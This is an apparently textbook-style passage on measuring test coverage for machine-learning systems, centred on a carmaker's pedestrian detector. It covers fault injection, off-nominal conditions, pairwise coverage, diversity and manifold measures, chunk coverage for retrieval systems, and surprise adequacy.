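Testers seldom have time to wait for faults such as a cracked lens to occur naturally, so they introduce them deliberately, a practice called fault injection. Possenti and colleagues provide a toolkit with 94 fault routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and 26 for radar. Each routine has four severity levels. The toolkit also labels every frame with the fault's category, its severity and the part of the sensor affected, so a reviewer can check a coverage claim against the data.

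For a detector with one camera, the 41 routines and four severity levels give 164 items. A team could cover all 164 in clear daylight and still miss problems that appear at night, when dirt that does little harm by day may spread headlamp glare. Combining every item with the 66 nominal cells would give 10,824 items. The 41 faults also form 820 pairs, before counting severity. The team has to choose the combinations its hazard analysis suggests are dangerous and record why it left out the rest.

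"Lost frames" is too vague for a coverage item unless the plan gives a duration. At 50 km/h, with a camera that takes ten frames a second, a car travels 1.4 metres during one lost frame and 28 metres during 20 lost in a row.

Each routine is also only a model of a fault. Tian and colleagues calculate the brightness of a pixel with rain on the lens as

I_r = (1 − L) × I_e + L × (t × I_e + (1 − t) × N)

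Here I_e is the original brightness, L is 1 under a streak of rain and 0 elsewhere, t is the streak's transparency, and N is random noise with an average of zero. If t is 0.7, a streak reduces a pixel's brightness from 200 to 140 on average. The simulated streaks therefore tend to darken the image, whereas a real drop can also brighten part of the image by catching a headlamp's light. Tests with this model provide useful evidence about rain on the lens but don't cover all its effects.

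An injected fault may also be unrelated to the failure that follows. Tian and colleagues check this by running each scenario with and without the fault. If the car hits a pedestrian both times, the fault did not cause the collision. They tested Baidu's Apollo driving system this way in simulation and reproduced more than 60% of the safety violations on a real vehicle, though the rest may not occur on the road.

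Testers should also check whether an injected fault reached the model. Ashmore and colleagues point out that a system may withhold images from a camera that has failed its built-in test. In such a system, injecting a fault of this kind at the camera exercises the built-in test, but the model never receives the damaged images.

### The pedestrian detector's two lists

The carmaker's team plans 12 off-nominal conditions and tests seven of them to the planned standard.

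| Kind | Planned conditions | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Internal faults and degraded images | Lost frames, dirty or wet lens, cracked lens, misaligned camera | 4 of 4 |
| Rare events inside the ODD | Person lying in the road, person pushing a bicycle, child running out between parked cars | 2 of 3 |
| Departures from the ODD | Hail, thick smoke, flooded road | 1 of 3 |
| Hostile inputs | Laser aimed at the camera, clothing with a pattern designed to defeat detectors | 0 of 2 |

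Under the first version of the plan, the complete result is:

| | Planned | Achieved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal cells | 66 | 54 | 81.8% |
| Off-nominal conditions | 12 | 7 | 58.3% |

Pooling the two lists gives 61 of 78, or 78.2%. This is close to the nominal figure because there are more than five times as many nominal cells as off-nominal conditions, and a reader would not guess from it that the team has yet to test five of the 12 off-nominal conditions. A team can even get a higher pooled figure by neglecting off-nominal conditions. If this team had filled all 66 nominal cells and tested no off-nominal conditions, the pooled figure would have been 84.6%.

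The pooled figure also combines items with different test requirements. A nominal cell requires 30 separate encounters, while an off-nominal condition might require a few injected faults at several levels of severity. The off-nominal figure of 58.3% also needs a breakdown, because it combines full coverage of the planned faults with no tests of hostile inputs.

When the team later narrowed the ODD to exclude snow at night, nominal coverage rose to 93.3%. The car could still encounter snow at night and must recognise it as a departure from the ODD, so it belongs on the off-nominal list. Until the team tests it, off-nominal coverage is 7 of 13, or 53.8%.

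### What counts as a pass

A rare event inside the ODD does not change the requirement. The detector must still find a person lying in the road, and the team can measure accuracy as usual. If frames are lost, however, the detector cannot find a pedestrian in them. For most faults, departures from the ODD and attacks, the team therefore tests whether the system detects the problem and responds safely. Monitors often handle this detection and response. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), traditional monitors often assume that perception output is correct, so learned perception needs monitors designed for it.

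The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests four responses to a sensor failure: using the last good value, using a constant safe value, using a value from another part of the system, or declaring the output incorrect. The test plan has to specify which response counts as a pass. Reusing the last good frame may be fine when a single frame is lost, but after two seconds the car has travelled 28 metres and the pedestrian has moved. A constant output of "pedestrian ahead" would make the car brake when no one is there, which can be dangerous in fast traffic.

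If the car cannot complete its trip, it should reach what ISO calls a minimal risk condition, a state that reduces the risk, such as being stopped in a safe place. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed about 35 seconds to stabilise the steering when the car handed them control. At 50 km/h, a car travels nearly 500 metres in that time. A test that stops as soon as the car requests a handover therefore ends too early.

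Checking that a system recognises the edge of its ODD takes a group of tests. In the SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues distinguish four cases: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each case, the system may recognise the boundary too early or too late, report it falsely or miss it, or hold its decision too briefly or too long. Six errors in each of four cases give 24 possible errors for a single boundary, such as the one where sleet turns to snow. The team can use this list to decide which errors are hazardous and need tests.

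A monitor that rejected every image would pass every test of whether it refuses inputs. In Sahu and Carlan's stop-sign study, a monitor reduced the share of missed signs in artificial snow from 32.6% to 7.9%, but the lower figure covers only the images that the monitor accepted. A report needs to give the share of images rejected alongside such a result. The team should also run the monitor on the nominal cells. With 30 encounters in each of 66 cells, a monitor that wrongly rejected 5% of encounters would interrupt 99 ordinary ones.

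## Black-box coverage of inputs and outputs

A carmaker that buys its pedestrian detector from a supplier may never see the network's weights or training data. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that governments often acquire models without full intellectual property rights to them. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* models that run on remote servers, where users can only send inputs and receive outputs. Testers can still measure coverage of the inputs and outputs in these cases. One such measure uses a full grid with every combination of operating conditions, but the grid quickly becomes too large, and somebody has to label every input with its conditions. Other black-box measures have fewer items to cover or need no labels.

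### Counting outputs

For a model that sorts images into classes, the tester can check how evenly the test inputs are spread over the classes. Guo and colleagues also describe a measure that counts inputs near a decision boundary. The tester identifies these inputs by the model's low confidence. For models that give one image several labels, two recent methods count combinations of labels. A detector that recognises pedestrians, cyclists and cars has three pairs of labels, and a test set with no image containing both a pedestrian and a cyclist covers at most two of them.

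Output counts can mislead because they include wrong outputs. If a detector labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, "cyclist" looks covered even if no test image contained a cyclist. The tester should count the true labels as well. Boundary measures need confidence scores, which a supplier's model may not return.

### Pairs of conditions

On the input side, t-way coverage is the usual alternative to a full grid. The tester chooses a number t and counts combinations of values from any t attributes. If Uₜ is the set of all valid combinations of this size, and Dₜ is the set of those that appear in the test data D, then

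t-way coverage of D = (number of combinations in Dₜ) ÷ (number of combinations in Uₜ)

The pedestrian detector's plan has three levels of light, four of weather, two of occlusion and three of distance. With t = 2, light and weather form 12 pairs of values, light and occlusion 6, light and distance 9, weather and occlusion 8, weather and distance 12, and occlusion and distance 6. The total is 53, or 52 after the team excludes fog at 50–80 metres.

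One test covers six pairs at once, one for each pair of attributes. But it contains only one of the 12 pairs of light and weather, so the team needs at least 12 tests. Twelve are enough if the team chooses them well:

| Weather | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Up to 20 m, visible | 20–50 m, partly hidden | 50–80 m, visible |
| Rain | 20–50 m, partly hidden | 50–80 m, visible | Up to 20 m, partly hidden |
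| Snow | 50–80 m, partly hidden | Up to 20 m, visible | 20–50 m, visible |
| Fog | Up to 20 m, partly hidden | 20–50 m, visible | Up to 20 m, visible |

Covering every cell would take 66 tests.

A single coverage percentage can hide a poorly covered pair of attributes. Kuhn gives an example with four yes-or-no variables and four tests, which cover 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. Coverage is 100% for two pairs of variables but only 50% for another, because the two variables in that pair were equal to each other in every test. A report should therefore give the lowest coverage for any pair of attributes alongside the total.

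### A failure that needs three conditions

Suppose the detector misses pedestrians on rainy nights because headlamps reflect off the wet road. The failure occurs only when rain, night and a distance of 50–80 metres are combined. The 12 tests include rain at night (up to 20 metres), rain at 50–80 metres (at dusk) and night at 50–80 metres (in clear weather). All 12 could pass, with 100% pair coverage, without revealing the failure.

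| t | Combinations required | Fewest tests that cover them all | Covered by the 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 52 | 12 | 100% |
| 3 | 97 | 33 | 49% |
| 4 | 66 | 66 | 18% |

With t = 3, the team would have to test distant pedestrians on rainy nights, though it could choose whether they are visible or partly hidden. With t = 4, it would have to test every cell of the full grid.

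Pair coverage can also make a real gap look small. The team's test data covered 90.9% of the cells but 98.1% of the pairs, because the missing combination, snow at night, accounts for six of the 66 cells but only one of the 52 pairs.

Pairwise coverage is a reasonable compromise for off-nominal conditions. The team can require each of the 164 combinations of camera fault and severity to appear at least once with each level of light, weather, occlusion and distance. This takes 656 tests, compared with 10,824 to test every combination in every nominal cell.

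### Do the failure studies apply to learned functions?

The case for t-way testing rests on studies of how many conditions it takes to make software fail. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) collected several in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. In one, which covered 109 medical device recalls with reports detailed enough to analyse, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six.

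The most complex medical device failure in LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* required four conditions: the device had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. Pairwise tests also did less well on a NASA program that planned spacecraft operations, where they found over 80% of some types of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interface.

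NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing all combinations of four to six values is, within reason, "effectively exhaustive". This takes far fewer tests than trying every possible input. A device with 20 settings of ten values each has 10²⁰ possible configurations. Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that covers all pairs of values with 180 tests, and they estimate that covering all combinations of four values would take about 20,000.

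None of these programs learned its behaviour from data. Few conditions are enough to trigger most failures, plausibly because programmers write decisions with few conditions. NIST's example of a fault, which appears when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, looks like a line of code. A neural network has no such line, since its output depends on every pixel, and it may miss a pedestrian because of the pattern on a coat, which is not among the four attributes.

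Like situation coverage, t-way testing relies on a uniformity hypothesis, but for ranges of values. Kuhn and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for many programs if testers choose the ranges well. But a detector that finds 93% of the pedestrians in a cell violates it there. Kuhn writes in his slides that the "code works for these" tested combinations, which is too strong a claim for a learned component. Cody and colleagues warn that testing each combination once may be inadequate.

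Combinations of conditions matter in driving. Kuhn cites a camera that missed a white truck against a bright sky, and sensors that missed pedestrians because of the car's changing angle in rain and the direction of the sun. But a few incidents cannot show that testing combinations of six conditions is always enough.

The choice of attributes may matter more than the choice of t. Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones, and its accuracy fell from 99% to 17% as the rotation increased to 90 degrees. They described each image by its digit, whether the digit contains a closed loop, the image's average darkness, and its position on a map learned by another network. Combinations of these attributes differed more between the upright and rotated images as accuracy fell. Without the map position, this relation disappeared, because rotation hardly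 changes the other attributes. A team that left out the map position could have reported full coverage and missed the cause of the failures.

NIST recommends checking that tests of autonomous systems cover all relevant combinations of inputs. This is a sensible minimum for a learned component, but the evidence does not show that such tests are effectively exhaustive.

### Diversity

Diversity measures score how different the tests are from one another. One of the simplest is Shannon's index, which ecologists use to describe the mix of species in a habitat. If a share pᵢ of the tests has value i of an attribute with s possible values, the normalised index is

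−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₛ ln pₛ) ÷ ln s

A test set with equal numbers of images from day, dusk and night scores 1 on the index. A set with 90% day, 5% dusk and 5% night scores 0.36. But the index measures one attribute at a time, so a set that scores 1 for both light and weather might contain snow only in its daytime images.

For images, a network trained for another purpose can turn each image into a list of numbers, called features. Geometric diversity is based on the volume that these lists span when treated as arrows in space. Two arrows that point in nearly the same direction span almost no area, so near-duplicate images add little. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several measures on four data sets and five networks, and found that geometric diversity was much more closely related to the number of faults a test set revealed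 than the white-box coverage measures were.

A diversity score is not measured against a list of required items, so it cannot show what a test set is missing. Images that no camera would produce can also raise the score, because they are very different from ordinary ones.

### Instance space

Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, tried to combine diversity with coverage for simulated driving tests. Their method, Test suite Instance Space Adequacy, draws every test as a point on a flat map:

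1. Describe each test by features such as speed, distance and number of right turns.
2. Group similar features, and choose one from each group so that the chosen set best predicts whether a test passes.
3. Project the tests onto two dimensions so that each feature, and the outcome, changes steadily from one side of the map to the other.
4. Measure the area of the regions where tests lie close together.
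5. Estimate the area that all feasible tests could occupy, and divide the first area by the second.

The last step gives the coverage figure. Neelofar and Aleti also measured the area where most tests fail, which they called the buggy region.

To find the outer boundary, the method starts from the extreme values of every feature and removes combinations that correlations make unlikely. For instance, if two features have a strong positive correlation, it excludes combinations of a high value of one with a low value of the other. This could remove the rare combinations that a safety team needs to test. If the correlations come from the test suite itself, they may also reflect the habits of the people who chose the tests.

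Neelofar and Aleti used two existing test suites, one with 28,964 tests of Baidu's Apollo and the other with 5,639 tests of lane keeping. They drew 30 samples of 2,500 tests each from these suites, setting the share of failing tests in each sample between 5% and 75%. They then checked which measures rose with the number of failures.

| Measure | Correlation with number of failures |
|---|---|
| Area of the buggy region | Very high and significant in both suites |
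| Coverage of the instance space | Moderate, not significant |
| Area of the whole instance space | Very low |
| Shannon's index | Positive in one suite, negative in the other |

The strong result is almost circular because the buggy region is computed from the failing tests, so a sample with more failures tends to have a larger region. Testers also cannot measure the region until they have run the tests, and it gives no information about untested conditions.

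The weak result for coverage is not conclusive either. The samples were all the same size, and the experimenters decided how many failures each contained, so there is little reason to expect a measure of how widely the tests spread to follow that number. The map can still help a team see where its tests are sparse, but the study gives no reason to treat a high coverage figure as a sign that the tests find faults.

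### Learned maps of the input

A tester can also let a network find the attributes. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, proposed manifold combination coverage, which uses a variational autoencoder. One half of this network, the encoder, compresses each image into a few numbers, and the other half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. If the tester uses d numbers and divides the range of each into k sections, then

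coverage = (number of cells that contain a test) ÷ kᵈ

The measure needs a reference set of images, typically the training data. A customer without the supplier's data would have to collect its own.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, by Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, illustrates the idea with handwritten digits on a map of 100 cells. A set of 45 test images covered 34 of them. Some cells were empty because the experimenters had deliberately left out 2s and 6s. Running the decoder on another empty cell produced a 0 in a style that the tests lacked.

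Nobody controls which features the numbers represent, so a reviewer cannot look up "rain at night" on the map. Giving each section an equal share of the reference images creates another safety problem. If only 1% of those images show snow, snow may share a section with ordinary weather.

Byun and colleagues tested the measure on nine networks, three for each of three tasks. They went through a large pool of images in random order and kept an image only if it raised coverage, up to a limit of 10,000. The table shows the share of selected images on which the networks failed. The last column shows this share when they ignored coverage and picked the images the network was least certain about.

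| Task | Random selection | Manifold coverage | Least certain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 11–12% | 7–8% | 31–41% |
| Predicting a car's steering angle | 16–17% | 31–65% | 56–78% |

On the third task, classifying small photographs, manifold coverage generally performed about as well as random selection. It did best on steering, where the pool came from different driving conditions than the training data. A team that mainly wants to find failures should start with the uncertain images, if the supplier's model outputs a measure of uncertainty, but this measure cannot identify which kinds of input are missing.

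The number of cells is also a problem. With seven numbers and five sections each, as in one experiment, the map has 78,125 cells, and 10,000 tests can cover at most 12.8% of them. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa) instead applies t-way coverage to the map, which leaves 525 pairs of sections to cover in this example. It also discards inputs unlike the reference data, so that meaningless images cannot raise coverage. The same filter may remove images affected by a cracked lens or a hailstorm, so the measure is unsuitable for a team's off-nominal list. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that uses combinations on the map to generate new tests, including rare ones.

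In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) tested how well input distribution coverage predicts the faults that a test set detects. They grouped misclassified images with similar features, treated each group as one fault, and counted a fault as detected if the test set contained at least one image from its group. Across seven types of network and six image collections, test sets with higher coverage detected more faults, but the relationship was usually curved and differed between networks. Coverage of 60% might therefore mean that the tests detect most faults in one network but few in another.

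Their remedy is to calibrate the measure for each network by drawing many subsets from the training data, measuring coverage and detected faults in each, and fitting a curve. The curve's predictions were typically off by 18 percentage points, so if the predicted detection rate is 80%, the actual rate could easily be 62%. Part of the relation between coverage and detected faults comes from subset size, because larger subsets tend to have more of both. A customer who has only the supplier's model cannot do this calibration, because it requires the labelled training data.

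### Chunk coverage for systems that look things up

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language system searches a collection of documents before it answers. The system splits the documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers. It does the same with the user's question, then gives a language model the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. If the search misses the relevant passage, the model may be unable to answer correctly.

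*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) defines coverage as the fraction of chunks in the collection that at least one test question retrieves. If the collection has 100 chunks and every question retrieves the same three, coverage is 3%, however good the answers are. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers to compute coverage, but must be able to see which chunks the system retrieved, and some suppliers' products show only the final answer.

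The experiment used one collection of hospital records and four of financial documents, and retrieved three chunks per question. Coverage was only 13% to 38% after every available question had run. In the collection with the lowest coverage, 3,454 questions retrieved 10,362 chunks, but only about 1,800 different ones.

Kim and colleagues then compared a random order of questions with one that puts questions retrieving new chunks first. The second order reached half of the attainable coverage 1.7 times faster on average. Attainable coverage is what the existing questions can reach, so half of it is between 7% and 19% of all chunks.

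Kim and colleagues report that the new order also revealed faults earlier, improving a standard score for early fault detection by 10% to 25%. The results for the financial collections fit that range, but for the hospital records, one of the five types of failure showed almost no improvement and another scored slightly better in random order. When a stronger language model wrote the hospital questions, the coverage-guided order scored better for all five types.

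The definition of a fault favours the coverage-guided order. Two failed questions count as the same fault if the overlap between their retrieved chunks exceeds 0.8, where overlap is the number of shared chunks divided by the number of distinct chunks the two questions retrieve between them. With three distinct chunks per question, the overlap can only be 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, so two failures count as the same fault only if the questions retrieve the same three chunks. A failed question that retrieves any new chunk therefore counts as a new fault, and the coverage-guided order puts such questions first. The experiment is good evidence that the method avoids repetitive tests, but weaker evidence that it finds different underlying problems sooner.

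The list of unretrieved chunks may be more useful than the score. For the hospital records, a language model wrote questions aimed at specific chunks that no earlier question had retrieved, yet about three quarters of the chunks were never retrieved. If a question written from a chunk about a drug allergy does not retrieve that chunk, either the question is poor or the search cannot find the information, and the team needs to know which.

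Kim and colleagues do not expect 100% coverage, because some chunks contain standard wording or fall outside the system's task. A team can exclude these chunks in its plan, but dividing by the attainable maximum would produce the same false 100% as in the pedestrian example.

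## Comparing test data with training data

Black-box measures are calculated without the training data, but an image that is hard for one model can be easy for another that trained on similar images. Ten thousand test images show little about new conditions if they come from the same drives as the training images. Even if no image appears in both sets, a video frame taken a tenth of a second after a training frame is almost a copy of it. Test images must also be relevant to the model's job, and photographs of cats would be new to a pedestrian detector but irrelevant to its job.

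Model-data measures help a team see where its tests lie between these extremes. Some compare the test and training data directly, using attributes people have chosen, and others compare the model's internal responses to them. All need the training data, and comparing responses also requires access to the model's neurons. A carmaker that buys its detector may therefore have to ask the supplier for the figures.

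### Combinations found in only one set

A direct comparison can list the attribute combinations that appear in one dataset but not in the other. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) turned this into a measure for machine-learning data, based on the same combinations of t attributes as t-way coverage. For two datasets A and B,

combination difference of A from B = (number of combinations in A but not in B) ÷ (number of combinations in A)

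The result is 0 if B contains every combination in A, and 1 if it contains none of them.

Suppose the carmaker compares its training images with an early batch of test images, looking only at pairs of light and weather:

| Weather | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Both sets | Both sets | Both sets |
| Rain | Both sets | Training only | Test only |
| Snow | Both sets | Training only | Neither |
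| Fog | Both sets | Test only | Training only |

The test images contain eight pairs, two of which (rain at night and fog at dusk) are missing from the training data. The difference of the tests from the training data is therefore 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. The difference of the training data from the tests is 3 ÷ 9, or 33%, because three of the nine pairs in the training data are missing from the test images.

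Snow at night appears in neither calculation because it is missing from both sets. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, describe a similar gap in a vehicle simulation that includes snow with cloudy skies and dry weather with sun, but never snow with sun. They therefore also calculate the share of all possible combinations that appear in at least one set. Here that share is 11 of 12.

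How much the test data should differ from the training data depends on the claim the tests are meant to support. For a claim about ordinary operation, the team should probably collect both training and test images of rain at night. For off-nominal conditions such as hail, a large difference is expected.

A single training image of rain at night would remove that pair from the difference, although the detector would learn little from it. One test with the right combination can be enough to expose a fault in ordinary software, but *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that one occurrence may not be enough to influence a model. The definition by Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker allows for this with a threshold T, counting a combination as part of the difference if it occurs more than T times as often in one set as in the other. With T = 10, snow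 by day would count if it appeared in 200 test images and only 12 training images. Choosing T is hard because uneven frequencies sometimes raised and sometimes lowered performance in the pilot study by Lanus, Lee and colleagues, and adding data did not always help.

### Do missing combinations predict failures?

*Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, by Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, describes two models that decide whether a satellite image contains an aircraft, one trained on a set of 21,151 images and the other on a set of 10,849. The model trained on the larger set lost accuracy on the smaller one, while the model trained on the smaller set did as well on the larger set as on its own. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues write that the combination difference could have predicted this. The example is a useful warning against judging training data by its size, but they explained a result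 they already knew, which is easier than predicting it.

Cody and colleagues provide more detailed evidence from their network, which was trained on upright handwritten digits and tested on rotated ones. They called a rotated image "covered" if the training data contained all six of its pairs of attribute values, and "not covered" otherwise.

| Rotation | Images not covered, out of 10,000 | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on images not covered |
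|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

Images with a missing pair were harder for the network to classify at every angle. But at 90 degrees it also misclassified 79% of the covered images, so covering a combination in the training data doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

The overall percentage was a poor guide to accuracy. The share of test combinations missing from the training data stayed between 5% and 10% at every rotation, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The share of training combinations missing from the tests rose from 4% to 28%. Cody and colleagues take this as evidence that coverage is related to error. However, a team worried about unfamiliar inputs would more naturally look at the first measure, which showed no trend. A report should give both measures, along with the number of images affected.

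The same comparison can help a team choose training data. When the network trained on digits rotated by 0, 15 and 30 degrees instead of 15 degrees alone, the number of uncovered test images fell from 1,337 to 232 out of 30,000. Accuracy on covered images rose from 75% to 85%. Some of this gain probably came from the mixed training set being a third larger and including one of the three angles in the test.

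### Road situations in a planner's training data

A trajectory planner chooses the path a car should follow over the next few seconds. In *What Did I Learn?*, published in October 2025, Braat and colleagues measured which road situations such a planner had learned from. They used recorded drives from NuPlan, a public dataset, and represented the scene every half second as a graph of lanes, crossings and vehicles. They then searched each graph for nine patterns, such as a straight road, a roundabout or a vehicle ahead. The set of patterns found in a scene defines its situation. If c(s) is the number of training scenes with the same set of patterns as scene s, then

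coverage(s) = min(n, c(s)) ÷ n

Here n is the number of scenes considered sufficient. Braat and colleagues set it to the average number of scenes per situation, which was over 2,000 in the Singapore data.

The planner was trained on 179,144 scenes from Singapore and tested on Boston. Only 287 of the Singapore scenes, or less than two and a half minutes of driving, show the car on a roundabout, so if n is 2,000, no roundabout situation can have more than 14% coverage. Traffic also differs between the two cities, with a vehicle ahead in 34% of the Boston scenes but only 11% of the Singapore scenes.

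The study multiplies coverage by (1 − complexity), where complexity depends on the variety of objects, the obstacles and the surrounding traffic, and calls the result competence. It does not report whether low coverage alone went with poor performance. The correlation between competence and the share of paths that ended more than two metres from the correct point was −0.10, and the correlations with three other measures of error were about −0.09. Errors were slightly less common where competence was high, but competence explained only about 1% of the variation. However, the share of paths that missed by more than two metres rose between the lowest and middle levels of competence.

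Braat and colleagues suggest that a planner can sometimes handle an unfamiliar situation correctly, and that the patterns may omit things that affect performance. One of these is probably the side of the road. Cars drive on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston, but none of the nine patterns records this, so a straight road in Boston counts as familiar. A developer can still use the counts to find out that the training data contain hardly any roundabouts.

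### Surprise

Testers can compare the model's internal responses to test data and training data to find differences that nobody has listed as attributes. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed measuring how much a network's response to a test input differs from its responses to the training data. They record the outputs of the neurons in a chosen layer as a list of numbers, called an activation trace, and treat each trace as a point in space.

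The distance form of surprise adequacy works for networks that sort inputs into classes. If the network labels a test image as a pedestrian, the tester calculates its surprise in three steps:

1. Find the nearest training image that the network also labels as a pedestrian, and call the distance to it a.
2. Measure the distance b from that training image to the nearest one with a different label, such as a cyclist.
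3. Divide a by b.

If a is 2 and b is 4, the surprise is 0.5. High values suggest that an image lies near a boundary between classes. This form does not suit a network that outputs a steering angle, because such a network has no classes to compare.

The likelihood form needs no classes. It makes a density estimate from the training traces, of the same kind that testers use to find thinly tested parts of an ODD. If f(x) is the estimated density at the test input's trace, then

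surprise = −ln f(x)

A density of 0.01 gives a surprise of 4.6, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe a third form, which measures the distance from the average training trace and adjusts it for the spread of the traces in each direction.

Individual surprise scores can help a team decide which images to label first. When Kim, Feldt and Yoo added test images in order of increasing surprise, accuracy fell, so the more surprising images were harder. Researchers still compare other ways of ranking tests with surprise. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) compares 23 existing methods, six of which are based on surprise.

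### From surprise to a percentage

Surprise has no natural list of coverage items, so the tester has to create one by choosing an upper limit U and dividing the range from 0 to U into equal buckets. Then

surprise coverage = (number of buckets that contain a test) ÷ (number of buckets)

Suppose five tests have surprise values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.9 and 1.7. Their coverage depends almost entirely on the settings:

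| Upper limit | Buckets | Buckets reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 20% |

Each test has one surprise value and can fill only one bucket, so covering 1,000 buckets takes at least 1,000 tests.

The upper limit is supposed to exclude irrelevant inputs, but there is no rule for setting it. Kim, Feldt and Yoo set it by hand, and their limits for the likelihood form ranged from 5 to 2,000 across four networks. With 1,000 buckets, the 10,000 ordinary test images of handwritten digits reached 29.5% coverage in the likelihood form and 46.0% in the distance form. Adding 5,000 images altered to fool the network raised coverage to 62.0% and 72.3%. As with diversity scores, a team could therefore raise coverage by adding unrealistic images.

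Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe dividing the range of observed values into buckets instead of using a preset limit. If that range comes from the tests themselves, one extreme image can lower coverage. With ten buckets from 0 to 1.7, the five tests described above would fill five buckets, giving 50% coverage. A sixth test with a surprise of 20 would stretch the range and put the other five tests into one bucket, so only two buckets would be filled and coverage would fall to 20%. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) say in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests should never lower a coverage measure. The team should therefore specify a fixed limit and fixed buckets in its coverage plan.

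### Choosing a layer, and training again

The choice of layer matters because it determines what the traces represent. Kim, Feldt and Yoo measured how well surprise separates altered images from ordinary ones. They scored it by the probability that a randomly chosen altered image has a higher surprise than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. For one kind of attack on a network that classifies small colour photographs, the likelihood form scored 0.93 at an early layer and 0.59 at the last hidden layer. For other attacks, deeper layers worked better. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) adds that the usefulness of surprise also depends on the network's architecture.

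Retraining the same network can also change the result. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained 100 networks with the same design on handwritten digits and found that the likelihood form's score for detecting attacks varied from 0.88 to 0.96. They recommend calculating this form on several trained networks and averaging the results. That is sensible for research, but only one network goes into the car, so the team needs the surprise values for that one and has to recalculate them after every retraining.

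More realistic changes, such as altered contrast, were harder to detect than attacks. The average score was 0.84 for the distance form and 0.78 for the likelihood form, so in about a fifth of random pairs of one ordinary and one corrupted image, the ordinary image was rated more surprising.

Computing time is now less of an obstacle. Weiss and colleagues cut the time needed to compute the distance form for 10,000 test digits on a laptop from nearly five minutes to 13 seconds. Computing time still grows with the size of the training set, but using only a third of the training images made little difference to detection.

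### Requirements that take the difference into account

An accuracy requirement is easier to meet if the test images closely resemble the training images. *Quantifying Dataset Properties for Systematic Artificial Neural Network Classifier Verification* (White, Hond and Asgari, 2020) introduces a measure of the dissimilarity between a test set and the training set, and proposes that a requirement specify how performance may change as dissimilarity grows. For example, a carmaker could require a detection rate of 95% on test sets with a dissimilarity of up to 0.2, and 90% on sets with a dissimilarity of up to 0.4. A supplier could not meet the whole requirement with near-copies of its training images.

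A single dissimilarity figure measures how much the two sets differ, but not in what way. Images with a slight colour tint and images of pedestrians in fog might be equally dissimilar to the training data but pose very different risks. The carmaker would therefore also have to specify which conditions the dissimilar test sets must contain.

### When the model cannot tell two inputs apart

Measures that rely on the model's responses have a more serious weakness. Suppose a pedestrian-detection network responds to a person in dark clothes at night almost exactly as it does to an empty road. It labels the frame "no pedestrian", and the frame's trace lies among those of thousands of empty roads in the training data. The distance form compares the frame with training images that have the same predicted label, so the frame's surprise is low. Removing every such frame from the test set would hardly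 change surprise coverage, even though the car might hit the pedestrians that the network misses.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo tested an attack that changes images of digits very slightly to make the network misread them. The likelihood form scored 0.38 at the last hidden layer, which means that the altered images tended to look less surprising than ordinary ones. It scored 0.99 at the first layer. Measuring several layers can therefore help, but a team looking for unknown gaps lacks the experimenters' knowledge of which images were altered.

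Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, show how the distance form can give a correctly classified image and a misclassified one almost the same surprise. They trained 129 deliberately faulty versions of three image classifiers and checked how well different test sets exposed the faults. The correlation with fault exposure was only 0.25 for surprise coverage, but 0.87 for their own measure, the average distance of the test traces from the centre of their true class. The comparison may favour their measure, because some test sets consisted of images generated to make the networks fail, and such images tend to lie far from their true class. Their measure also has no list of items to cover, so it cannot replace a coverage figure. Using the true label does help, though, because the trace of a pedestrian misclassified as empty road is then compared with the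 pedestrian class and lies far from its centre.

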